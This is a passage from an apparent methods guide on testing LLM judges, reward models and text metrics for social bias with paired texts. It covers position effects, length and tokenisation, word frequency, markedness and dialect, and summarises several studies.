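An LLM judge can grade each candidate separately or compare two candidates side by side. In separate grading, the judge gets one version at a time, so it can't tell which word the tester changed. It returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict for each version, and the tester then calculates the gap. The drawback is that the scale is coarse, as with the translation scores of 85, 90, 95 and 100, so two versions can tie even when the judge has a small preference for one.

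Side-by-side grading can pick up smaller preferences, but if the two texts differ only in "he" and "she", the judge can easily detect what is being tested and may answer differently than it would in ordinary use. A judge that must choose a winner also has to base the choice on something, even if it would rate the texts equally, so the instructions should allow a tie.

Position can matter too. Suppose a judge has no gender preference but picks whichever text comes first 60% of the time. A tester who always puts the male version first would find that it wins 60% of comparisons. In log-odds, let g be the preference for version A and f the preference for the first position:

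A shown first: g + f

A shown second: g − f

Average: g

Running every pair in both orders removes the position effect if the effect is equally strong in both. If the tester gets only one verdict per order, a common rule is to count a win when the same version wins both times and a tie otherwise.

Repeated runs on the same transcript can also give different verdicts, because a language model's output is usually partly random. If a judge passes a transcript with probability 0.9, two independent runs will give different verdicts 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The tester can run each version many times and compare the pass rates to separate any effect of the edit from this variation.

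Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most likely word each time, removes most of the randomness but also hides how likely each verdict was. A fall in the probability of passing from 51% to 49% would change the verdict, while a much larger fall from 95% to 55% would not. Comparing the word probabilities directly avoids both problems, where the developer makes them available.

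### Group labels in side-by-side judging

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed a judge two different responses to the same question, followed by a sentence about each response's author, such as one describing a man and one describing a woman. They then swapped the labels and asked again. The responses stayed in the same positions, so neither their quality nor their order could explain a change in the verdict. Six judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts at temperature zero.

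The test measures how much the judge's rate of choosing the first response changed when the labels were exchanged. For gender, the reported shifts ranged from 6 points in favour of women to 4 in favour of men. For race, they ranged from 3 points in favour of white authors to 8 in favour of Black authors. With 100 pairs, each point is one verdict, so most of these shifts came from a few verdicts.

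Other labels had much larger effects. On creative texts, calling an author educated instead of uneducated shifted verdicts by 8 to 74 points, depending on the judge. This works as a positive control, since it shows that the method can detect a reaction to labels. For age, the reported shifts favoured authors labelled old over those labelled young, by as much as 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku on creative texts.

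The results suggest that the judges had no large overall preference for either gender, but they don't quite support Marioriyad and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender labels in these tasks. The researchers define their measure as the share of verdicts that change, but they report a net difference, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. If exchanging the labels moved 12 verdicts toward women and 10 toward men, the reported shift would be only 2 points, although 22 verdicts had changed.

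The judges' explanations were a poor guide to how much their verdicts shifted. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' race in 46% of its explanations, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. On the creative texts, where Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted most, no judge's explanation mentioned age.

### Group signals in separate grading

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used the same kind of label with separate grading. They added a note about the author's social identity to an unchanged answer, and seven judges scored it from 1 to 10. Such notes need careful wording. One of their negative examples attributes the answer to "an extremist", which describes someone's views or conduct more than membership of a social group, so a lower score after that note would not show bias against a race, gender or religion.

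The most extensive workplace test is *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, by researchers at the company Observe.AI. Eighteen language models graded 3,000 real customer-service transcripts one at a time. For each one, they answered yes-or-no questions about the employee's performance, gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 and wrote coaching notes. The researchers changed the employee's name and pronouns, and in some versions added other signs of identity. They then calculated two measures:

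Flip rate = number of pairs with different verdicts / number of pairs

Mean absolute score difference = average of |score of version A − score of version B|

| Change to the transcript | Average flip rate | Average difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6.78% | 4.12 points |
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.02% | 4.65 points |
| Ethnicity, name and language cues | 9.71% | 10.34 points |

A flip rate near 7% would matter to employees, because such grades can affect pay and promotion. But the flip rate doesn't show whether the changes favored women or men. Random variation also raises both measures. A judge that gave its usual answer 96.5% of the time would change its verdict between two runs on the same transcript about 6.8% of the time.

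Some edits also change more than the intended attribute. One gender edit replaces "Michael" with "Priya", which also changes the apparent ethnicity. The language cues include a few Spanish words for a Hispanic employee. A second language model checked that the altered transcripts kept their meaning, but a judge might still react to the mixture of languages. The rise from 6.02% to 9.71% therefore can't be attributed to ethnicity alone.

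Reporting how many verdicts changed in each direction would avoid the weaknesses of both the flip rate in the contact-centre study and the net shift used by Marioriyad and colleagues. If 3,000 pairs produced 203 changed verdicts, a split of 150 against women and 53 against men would be strong evidence of a gender effect, while a split of 103 and 100 would not.

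## Length and tokenisation

Changing a group term often changes the length of the candidate. "Trans woman" has one more word than "woman", and the name "Emilee" may have more tokens than "Emily". Most scorers are sensitive to length, so part of a score gap may come from the extra words or tokens.

### How length affects metrics

When a candidate of c words is shorter than its reference of r words, BLEU multiplies the score by a brevity penalty of e^(1 − r/c). Against a 12-word reference, an 11-word candidate loses about 9% of its score to this penalty and a 12-word candidate loses nothing. A candidate that is too long loses points because each extra unmatched word lowers the share of its words that match.

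Name length can affect BERTScore even though it has no brevity penalty, because the score averages over tokens and a name with more tokens gets more weight. Suppose the reference has "the applicant" where the candidates have a name. In each candidate, the nine other tokens match the reference perfectly, and every piece of the name has a similarity of 0.4 to its closest match. With a one-token name, the average over the candidate's tokens is (9 + 0.4) / 10 = 0.94. With a three-token name, it is (9 + 1.2) / 12 = 0.85. The gap is 0.09 even though each piece matches equally well.

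### Summing or averaging log probabilities

The log probabilities used in BARTScore and PRISM are negative, and closer to zero for more likely tokens. Some implementations add them up, and others divide the total by the number of tokens. This choice can affect whether a test finds a gap.

Take a ten-token sentence with a total of −20, of which a one-token name contributes −3. The other nine tokens contribute −17. Now replace the name with one that has three tokens, and assume that the rest of the sentence stays equally likely:

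| Name | Tokens in sentence | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, contributing −3 | 10 | −20 | −2.00 |
| Three tokens, contributing −7 | 12 | −24 | −2.00 |
| Three tokens, contributing −6 | 12 | −23 | −1.92 |

With the −7 name, a summing scorer shows a gap of 4, which means this sentence is about 55 times less likely than the original under the model. An averaging scorer shows no gap, because the two extra tokens lower the total by 4, or 2 each, which is exactly the sentence's average per token. With the −6 name, the averaging scorer gives the longer version a higher score than the original, although the longer version is about 20 times less likely under the model.

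*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) explains that tokenisation changes how a sentence's log probability divides among its parts, but not the total. The gap of 4 in the sum therefore reflects how unlikely the model finds the name, which depends partly on how rare it is, and is not simply a penalty for having more pieces. Dividing the sum by the token count makes the score depend on the tokeniser.

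In practice, sums still tend to favour shorter sentences, since every additional token usually lowers the total. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese*, tested whether language models give a grammatical sentence a higher score than an ungrammatical one that is nearly the same. These are the results for one small model:

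| Score | Accuracy when the grammatical sentence is shorter | Equal length | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 95.6% | 88.2% | 60.8% |
| Average | 66.2% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Sum divided by the square root of the token count | 87.6% | 88.2% | 81.6% |

Dividing by the square root of the token count is a compromise between summing and averaging. In the −7 example it gives a gap of 0.60. Liu and colleagues divided by the token count raised to a power between 0 (a plain sum) and 1 (a plain average), and the best power varied by language: about 0.5 for Chinese, between 0.2 and 0.4 for English, and 1 for Dutch.

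Someone testing an existing scorer should keep its formula, since changing it would mean testing a different scorer. It also helps to calculate the other version, whether that is the sum or the average. If an averaging scorer shows no gap but the sums differ a lot, the token counts may be hiding a difference in how the model treats the two names. The problem mostly disappears when the model predicts the reference, since the scored tokens are then the same for both candidates.

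### Learned preferences for length

Reward models and LLM judges have no explicit length term, but they can learn to prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses are over-represented among preferred answers in training data. It also describes a similar effect with rubrics. In one study, criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, and longer responses tended to satisfy more of them.

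Reward models' preference for longer responses is hard to remove because length is partly a real sign of quality. Two methods of weakening it also lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer response. The link between length and quality hardly justifies a gap in a paired test, though, because an extra token in a name adds nothing useful to the answer.

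Reward models can be biased against longer answers as well as towards them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to school mathematics questions, one correct and one incorrect. Each correct answer had a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a padded version, averaging 477. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer equally often in either version. An older model based on DeBERTa chose it much more often when it was padded, while several newer models chose it less often. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for length from the training data had overcorrected.

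LLM judges also vary in how they respond to length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one version was about 2.8 times as long but no better. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It also gives the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated for the same judges on MT-Bench, a popular benchmark.

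| Judge | Preference for padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

All 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested had correlations below 0.011. Correlations this low are hard to reconcile with the results for padded answers, and they would be surprising even for unbiased judges, since longer answers are often better. The padding test is closer to a paired test because it tries to hold content fixed, but it is small, and the −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 represents a net difference of only six pairs.

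*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence of a preference for longer answers. Eight judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each ranked eight answers to each of 620 questions from doctors. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after accounting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. The longer answers may also have been more complete, so length alone may not explain the difference.

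A learned preference for length would hardly affect most paired tests. If the same relationship between length and rank holds for small changes, one extra word in a 200-word answer would improve its rank by about 0.01 places, and adding "I am a woman." to a 50-word answer would improve it by about 0.15. Length preferences are therefore mainly a concern when the edit adds a whole phrase or the candidates are very short.

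### Why some names have more tokens

A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, built largely from strings that are common in a sample of text. It keeps a common name whole and breaks a rare one into pieces, so two one-word names can have different token counts. The count also depends on the tokeniser. BERT's tokeniser keeps "Nancy" whole, while the one used by RoBERTa and GPT-2 splits it into "N" and "ancy".

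An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, examined 5,748 first names from US voter files and found that White and male names were more likely than others to be single tokens. They then tested whether race and gender still mattered among names with equal token counts. They put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and recorded, for each name, which words in a wrong answer made a BERT-based model more likely to choose that answer. For example, "violent" might raise the likelihood more for one name, and "quiet" more for another.

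If the model treated two groups alike, these patterns would identify a name's group only about half the time. In most comparisons between groups with the same token count, they identified it nearly every time. For example, they perfectly distinguished single-token Black female names from single-token White female names. One exception was single-token Asian names, where the patterns didn't distinguish male names from female names. Token count also made a difference among names of the same race and gender. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

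The experiment shows that token count can't explain all the differences between groups. It doesn't show which group the models treated worse, or how large a score gap would be, because the models answered questions rather than scored texts.

Newer tokenisers have the same imbalance. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 497,583 first names against 12 tokenisers associated with language models. Only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12, and 23,095 in at least one. Among 7,469 fairly common names clearly associated with one race and gender, the share that were single tokens in at least one tokeniser ranged from 12.1% for Black female names to 64.8% for White male names.

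Much of the difference between groups in how often names are single tokens could be due to some names being rarer or longer, so Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for both. They report the odds of a name being a single token, which is the chance that it is one divided by the chance that it isn't. After adjustment, the odds for Black names were 0.42 times those for White names, compared with 0.47 times for Hispanic names and 1.55 times for Asian and Pacific Islander names. The odds for male names were 3.36 times those for female names.

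They also looked for effects inside three language models. They paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens from the same racial and gender group, matched on frequency and length, and inserted them into otherwise identical applications. They then measured how strongly each model's provisional next-word probabilities, taken halfway through its processing, favoured positive adjectives such as "competent". On average, the probabilities favoured these adjectives more for single-token names in hiring, lending and fellowship applications.

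The effect was large in Qwen, small in Llama and mixed in Ministral. For hiring, the effect reversed by the time the models produced their output, so we can't infer from it which names a finished score would favour. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that tokenisation causes the difference, because they couldn't observe how often each name appeared in the training data.

### Comparing the controls

The most direct control is to run every name through the scorer's own tokeniser and pair only names with equal counts. Nayeem and Rafiei's matching formula can help choose among the remaining names:

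mismatch = |Δ log(count)| + 0.25 |Δ letters| + 1.5 |Δ race share| + 1.5 |Δ gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

Δ is the difference between the two names' values, and "count" is the number of people with the name. "Race share" is the proportion of those people who belong to the name's main racial group, and "gender share" is the equivalent for gender. The formula was used to pair names within one group, but a tester could also use it to pair names that have the same token count and come from different groups. The two share terms would then favour pairs whose names signal their groups about equally strongly.

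Suitable names can be scarce. An and Rudinger wanted 30 names for each combination of race, gender and token count, but with the RoBERTa and GPT-2 tokeniser they found only 12 single-token Black female names and 8 single-token Hispanic female ones. Names that meet strict matching criteria may also be unusual for their group. Some companies don't publish their scorers' tokenisers, which rules out exact matching.

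Swapping a term is usually better than adding one. "A Muslim teacher" and "a Christian teacher" have the same number of words, while "a teacher" has one fewer. Token counts may still differ after a swap, so the tester has to check them. A swap also measures only the difference between two named groups, not the effect of mentioning religion at all.

To study that effect, the tester can add a neutral word to the version without a group term, such as "local" in "a local teacher", and choose one with as many tokens as "Muslim". This controls for length, but the meaning of "local" could itself raise or lower the score. Using several neutral words makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

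Regression can use all the pairs, including those with unequal lengths. For each pair, the tester calculates the signed gap and the difference in token count, and fits a line:

gap = a + b × (difference in tokens) + error

The slope b estimates the effect of each additional token, and a is the gap we would expect if token counts were equal. Suppose group A's names score 0.05 higher on average, group B's names have 1.5 more tokens, and each additional token lowers the score by 0.02. Token count then accounts for 0.03 of the gap, leaving an adjusted gap of 0.02.

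*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a similar correction for LLM judges, in which Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that included answer length and then removed the length term. This brought the judges' rankings of chatbots closer to rankings based on users' votes. But regression assumes a particular shape for the relationship between length and score. If every name in group B has more tokens than every name in group A, no pair has equal counts, and the adjusted gap is an extrapolation. Matching names by token count is more trustworthy if there are enough names to do it, but otherwise regression is more practical.

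### Whether to control for token count at all

A serious objection to controlling for token count is that it can hide unequal treatment. If tokenisers break up Black women's names more often than White men's, and the scorer marks down names with more pieces, then Black women get lower scores. Controlling for token count removes this part of the gap from the result, but the applicants still get the lower scores. An and Rudinger likewise write that even if tokenisation were the main cause of unequal treatment, finding this out would not resolve the fairness concern.

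Token count is partly a mediator, meaning that group affects token count, which in turn affects the score. Adjusting for token count removes this indirect effect, so the adjusted estimate is a poor measure of the total harm. The objection to adjusting seems right when the question is how the scorer treats people in practice.

The argument for using the unadjusted gap is weaker when the difference in token counts comes from the tester's choice of names. A tester who picks common names for one group and rare, distinctive ones for the other will create a larger difference than exists in the population. The unadjusted gap reflects what people would experience only if the tester samples names roughly in proportion to how many people have them.

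With names sampled in this way, the unadjusted gap estimates the total difference in scores between the groups, whatever its cause. The adjusted gap estimates how much of that difference would remain if the names had equal token counts. The names may still differ in rarity or in what they suggest about class, so the adjusted gap isn't the "true" bias. We therefore recommend reporting both estimates, along with the token counts and the tokeniser used.

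In the regression example, the unadjusted gap is 0.05 and the adjusted gap is 0.02. A developer deciding whether to use the scorer should look mainly at the unadjusted gap. The adjusted gap is more useful for working out what to fix, since it suggests that a tokeniser that treated the names alike might remove up to three-fifths of the unadjusted gap. The adjusted gap can also be larger than the unadjusted one. If a scorer averages log probabilities, extra tokens can raise the score of a name to which the model assigns a low probability, and the unadjusted gap may then be close to zero.

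## Fluency, word frequency and unstated defaults

Two candidates can have the same number of tokens, contain no errors and still differ in how natural they sound. "The male nurse" and "the female nurse" are both correct, but people seldom write the second, because many assume that a nurse is a woman. A scorer that rates familiar wording higher could give the first phrase a higher score even if gender had no other effect on the result.

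The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, it is:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log p(token | the tokens before it))

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. One word can noticeably change the perplexity of a short candidate. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 20% at some point in a ten-token sentence and "she" a probability of 5%. If every other token stays equally likely, the version with "she" has about 15% higher perplexity.

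### Why scorers respond to familiar wording

BARTScore and PRISM scores depend directly on how likely the wording is, because they are log probabilities. Reward models and LLM judges also start out as models that predict text, and they may keep some preference for likely wording after later training.

There is good evidence that LLM judges favour low-perplexity text. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of summaries with those of human experts. GPT-4's top-rated summaries had lower average perplexity than the experts' top-rated summaries, and its low-rated summaries had higher perplexity than the experts' low-rated ones. GPT-4 also tended to give lower ratings when the source article had high perplexity, although it wasn't rating the article. The experts' ratings showed no such link. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024)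 found that nearly all the judges it tested rated lower-perplexity responses higher, whether or not the judge had written them.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour responses from their own model family, such as Llama or Qwen. On average, a response got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from judges in three other families. Same-family text was also easier for the judge to predict, with typical token probabilities about twice as high. Adding predictability to a regression shrank the same-family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't interpret this as causal, since some other feature of a response could raise both its predictability and the judge's support for it. They suggest an experiment that changes predictability while holding quality fixed.

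Christian and colleagues compared the scores ten reward models gave to single words with how often those words appear in English. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, more common words scored significantly higher in all ten models. But positive words also tend to be common, and after adjusting for sentiment the effect remained significant in only two models. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, it remained significant in eight. Sentiment can't easily explain that result, and the researchers suspect that a preference for common words carries over from the underlying language models.

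### Naming the default group

Markedness is the habit of naming a group only when it departs from the assumed default. American writers are more likely to specify "female CEO" than "male CEO", and more likely to mention that someone is Black than that someone is White. A template that names every group therefore produces some phrases that people rarely write, such as "White president".

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, argue that this can distort bias tests. They trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They then filled templates with terms for six racial or ethnic groups and recorded how often each classifier wrongly labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative. For each group they calculated:

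Gap = error rate for the group − average error rate across all groups

| Template set | Example | Wrong "negative" labels for text naming White people |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage" | Significantly above average in most models |
| NS-Prompts (job descriptions, all neutral) | "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" | Above average in RoBERTa and Llama 2, near average in the others |
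| Regard | "[Person of a given race] was a pimp" | Above average in many models, but by less |

Text naming White people was also less likely than average to get a wrong "positive" label. This held for every model on the first two sets and for many models on the third. To check whether the classifier training had caused the pattern, Kohankhaki and colleagues prompted four of the language models to classify the Amazon sentences directly, and got similar but noisier results.

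Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are really prejudiced against White people. They hypothesize that the models make more mistakes on "White" because writers usually don't mention that someone is White, which makes the templates unlike the text the models learned from. They did not test this by measuring how familiar each sentence was to the models.

The hypothesis is plausible but doesn't explain every result. Text naming African Americans often showed the same pattern of errors, even though writers tend to name that group. Phrases such as "White heritage" and "White culture" may also have negative associations, because they often appear in discussions of racism. This would fit the weaker results for the job descriptions, where "White cartoonist" is unusual but has no such association. Two of the newer models, Llama 3 and Mistral, had the smallest differences between groups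 in wrong "negative" labels. Kohankhaki and colleagues take this as a small sign of improvement, but the smallest OPT model, which is older, came close to Mistral, so the trend isn't clear.

Whatever the cause, an effect like this can hide a bias as well as create one. Suppose a scorer takes 0.05 off one candidate for describing someone as Black, and 0.04 off the paired candidate for describing them as White, because "White" is unusual to specify. The penalties differ by only 0.01, so the tester might conclude that the scorer treats the groups almost equally.

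### Reward models and African American Language

Social bias is even harder to separate from a reaction to unusual wording when the paired texts differ in dialect, because the whole text changes. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on paired texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation.

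Their main data came from RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They removed items containing computer code, which left 1,843. They then translated the prompts and responses using two sets of ten rules. One set changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other changes spellings to reflect pronunciation.

A reward model is accurate on an item if it gives the better response the higher score. Accuracy was lower on the translated items for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and by as much as 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly scored a refusal higher for the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored a response that gave the PIN as 1234 higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

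Mire and colleagues then tested whether the models scored one dialect higher than the other. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, which expresses an average difference relative to the spread of the data. Here a positive d means that the mainstream version scored higher. They also ran this test on 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them tweets in African American Language that people had rewritten in mainstream English. These are the results for eight of the models:

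| Reward model | d, rule-translated pairs | d, human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 0.87 | −0.26 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Matter-7B | 0.57 | −0.44 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.44 | 0.34 |

On the rule-translated pairs, all 17 models favoured mainstream English, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. On the human-written pairs, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference.

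One possible explanation for the difference is that the rules produce unnatural text. Speakers of African American Language rated social media posts translated with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. An AI assistant's formal answers probably sound stranger when translated with the same rules. For example, one translated response in the study contains a request for the user to "uploat" some test results.

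Mire and colleagues also ran the texts through a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles the language of different groups. Its average estimate for African American Language was 6% for the original better responses, 10% for the translated ones and 39% for the human-written texts in that dialect. The translation lowered the reward scores a lot but raised the classifier's estimate only slightly. This suggests that much of the penalty was for odd wording, although the classifier was trained on tweets and may not work well on long answers.

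The human-written pairs have no prompts, so Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty prompt. The pairs also contain tweets, which are unlike the responses that these models learned to score. A small or reversed gap on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model would treat the dialect fairly in ordinary use.

The two sets also differ in which version was written first. The mainstream version is the original in the rule-translated pairs and the rewrite in most of the human-written ones. All 17 models scored the original higher on average in the rule-translated set, and 11 did in the human-written set. A general penalty for rewritten text would partly explain this pattern, but it wouldn't explain why six models favoured mainstream English in both sets.

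Five of the 17 models, including Matter, SOLAR and Qwen1.5, score a response by how much preference training raised its probability. This should cancel some of the preference for familiar text that the model had before that training. These five models had the three smallest gaps on the rule-translated pairs and the three strongest preferences for African American Language on the human-written pairs. But Qwen1.5 had the strongest preference for mainstream English on the human-written pairs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

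Mire and colleagues also ran a test that kept the prompt fixed and changed only the dialect of the response. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored the mainstream response higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. This rules out the change of prompt as the cause, but the responses were the same rule-translated ones, so unnatural wording could still explain the lower scores. The study gives strong evidence that these models mark down rule-translated text, and much weaker evidence about the dialect as people write it.

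Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found smaller effects with a different kind of test. Yang gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both dialects, each followed by the same correct answer. The mainstream version scored higher on algorithm problems, while the African American version scored slightly higher on logic and planning. All the effects were small, with d no larger than 0.25 in either direction. Only the problem changed dialect, so the study didn't measure how the models score responses written in African American Language. The gaps also compare scores across prompts, and reward model training leaves those differences partly arbitrary.

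Yang also scored single tokens under a fixed prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". These tokens differ in much more than dialect, so the result provides little evidence about how the models treat the same content in dialect and mainstream text.

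### Typing errors and verdicts about bias

Misspellings and missing punctuation also make text less familiar, and they can change a judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied judges that detect bias. They started with 3,822 responses from a language model to questions such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. Each judge decided whether a response supported the first person, the second person or neither. Ryu and colleagues then added typing errors or informal spellings, removed punctuation, or combined these changes, and asked the judges again.

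The table shows the results at an intensity that Ryu and colleagues consider close to real user text. "Neutral to biased" means that the judge first chose neither person and then chose one of them. The table leaves out verdicts that switched from one person to the other.

| Judge | Typing errors: neutral to biased | Typing errors: biased to neutral | Combined: neutral to biased | Combined: biased to neutral |
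|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |

Typing errors turned about 11% of Llama's neutral verdicts into biased ones but only about 0.1% of its biased verdicts into neutral ones. Llama judged about 55% of the clean responses neutral, so the number of neutral verdicts available to change can't explain this imbalance. The data contains 42 questions with different pairs of names, and under combined noise the change to "biased" was more common for 41 of them, so a few unusual questions didn't cause it either. For GPT-5.4, the difference between the two directions was too small to distinguish from chance.

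Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in the whole response to reach a neutral verdict, whereas a fragment can be enough for it to choose a person. They call the new verdicts fabricated bias, but they didn't check whether the judge chose the person a stereotype would suggest, and for categories such as disability the names give no clue to who that would be. The judge may sometimes have just matched a misspelled name to one of the options. The study therefore shows that noise makes weaker judges choose a person, but it doesn't show that noise makes them more prejudiced.

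In another condition, Ryu and colleagues replaced social media fillers such as "lol" with particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English, such as "lah" and "yaar". This made little difference, with Llama changing 10.6% of its verdicts with the fillers and 12.0% with the particles. Departing from edited English seems to matter more than the particular words used. This gives some support to the idea that respelling contributed to the penalties in the rule-translated dialect test, though Ryu and colleagues studied a different task and deliberately left grammar unchanged.

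In a paired test on noisy text, both candidates should contain the same errors. Even a simple noise program can introduce different ones. For example, Ryu and colleagues' rule for typing errors skips words of one or two letters, so it would never misspell "he" but could turn "she" into "hse". Testers can avoid this by leaving the sensitive term unchanged and either choosing the other errors by hand or copying them from one candidate to the other.

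### Naturalness ratings and unmarked versions

The simplest control is to ask people how natural each candidate sounds. Each rater should see only one version of a pair, since someone who sees both may guess the purpose and try to rate them equally. The tester can then drop pairs whose ratings clearly differ, or check whether the score gap persists among pairs with similar ratings. Both versions need ratings, because the 3.01 for the dialect translations is hard to interpret when the original posts might have been rated 3.2 or 4.8.

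Raters of dialect versions should speak the dialect, since other people may call it unnatural simply because it is unfamiliar. When versions differ in markedness, raters may share the assumption that the tester is worried about. If they find "female surgeon" more natural than "male surgeon", their ratings describe usage correctly, but that usage reflects a belief that surgeons are normally men.

Another control is to include an unmarked version, which doesn't name a group at all. Suppose a scorer gives these results:

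| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| "The cartoonist won a prize" | 0.70 |
| "The White cartoonist won a prize" | 0.64 |
| "The Black cartoonist won a prize" | 0.62 |

The two named groups' scores differ by only 0.02, but naming any race seems to lower the score by at least 0.06 compared with the unmarked version, perhaps because the detail is irrelevant or the sentence is longer. Adding a neutral adjective, as in "the local cartoonist", can help separate these possibilities.

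The most important comparison depends on how people write where the scorer will be used. If they usually don't mention a White person's race, the realistic gap is the 0.08 between "the cartoonist" and "the Black cartoonist". But this gap mixes the effect of race with the effect of mentioning it, so it can't show that the scorer would treat a White cartoonist better than a Black one if the text mentioned race for both.

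The tester can also choose a more natural signal than a group label. English normally requires a pronoun for a person, so "she" and "he" avoid the awkwardness of "the male CEO", and a name can suggest ethnicity without an added adjective. Kohankhaki and colleagues point to studies that identify groups from metadata or people's own descriptions of themselves. This approach avoids artificial wording, but the texts come from different people and are no longer exact pairs.

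### Matching on frequency or perplexity

Testers can easily look up word frequencies and choose terms that are about equally common. But the frequency of a single word can mislead, because a very common word like "White" can be part of a rare phrase like "White cartoonist". Counting whole phrases is better where a large enough collection of text is available, although many phrases will still be too rare to count reliably.

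Perplexity takes the whole sentence into account, so it works for rare phrases too. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used it to investigate why LLM judges often prefer answers in English to answers in other languages. They compared two regressions:

Preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity)

Preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity) + effect of the languages

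If the second regression, which adds the languages, explains the verdicts better, the languages matter in some way that measured perplexity doesn't capture. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, adding them helped most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. Someone testing a scorer for social bias could use the same method, with the sensitive term in place of the languages.

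Errors in measuring perplexity can make this control too weak. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the judge's own style so that perplexity would reflect how surprising the content was, not the phrasing. They acknowledge that some differences in phrasing probably remained, which could make perplexity look less important than it is and language look more important. In a paired test, the same problem could lead the tester to attribute part of a fluency effect to the sensitive term.

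### Why perplexity is a doubtful control

Adjusting for perplexity can also remove too much, because the language model that calculates it may share the bias under test. Suppose a scorer gives "she" 0.08 more than "he" in the sentence about the clerk, and a regression attributes 0.06 of that gap to the lower perplexity of the "she" version. The adjusted gap is only 0.02. But the perplexity may be lower because the language model associates clerks with women. If so, the adjustment has removed most of the stereotype that the test was meant to detect.

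The problem can be extreme with BARTScore. If the tester calculates perplexity with the same model and input as the score, and the candidates have equal token counts, perplexity completely determines the score. The adjusted gap will then be zero no matter how biased the metric is.

Using a different model avoids this exact circularity, but models trained on similar text are likely to have similar associations. Yang measured how well nine base models from three families predicted matched texts in the two dialects. All nine predicted African American English less well, by an average of about 0.56 log units per token, or roughly 75% higher perplexity. If a reward model gives the dialect lower scores because its base model was trained on little of it, controlling for perplexity would hide this unequal treatment. Frequency counts have a similar weakness, since they reflect whom people have written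 about and which groups they thought worth naming.

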